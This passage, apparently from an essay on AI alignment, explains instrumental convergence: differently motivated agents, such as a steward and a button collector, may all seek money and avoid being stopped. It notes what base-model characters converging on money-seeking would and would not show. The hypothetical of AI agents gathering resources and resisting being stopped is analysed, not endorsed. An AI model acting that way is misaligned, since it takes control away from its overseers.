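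The probability of a harmful action can also differ from the probability of any particular goal. The steward and the button collector want different things, but both could use money and both have reason to avoid being stopped. AI theorists use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to take some of the same steps. If base-model characters with 20 different goals all tried to get money, this would suggest that harmful behaviour depends less on the choice of goal than the variety of goals makes it appear. It would not show that the network itself wanted money.
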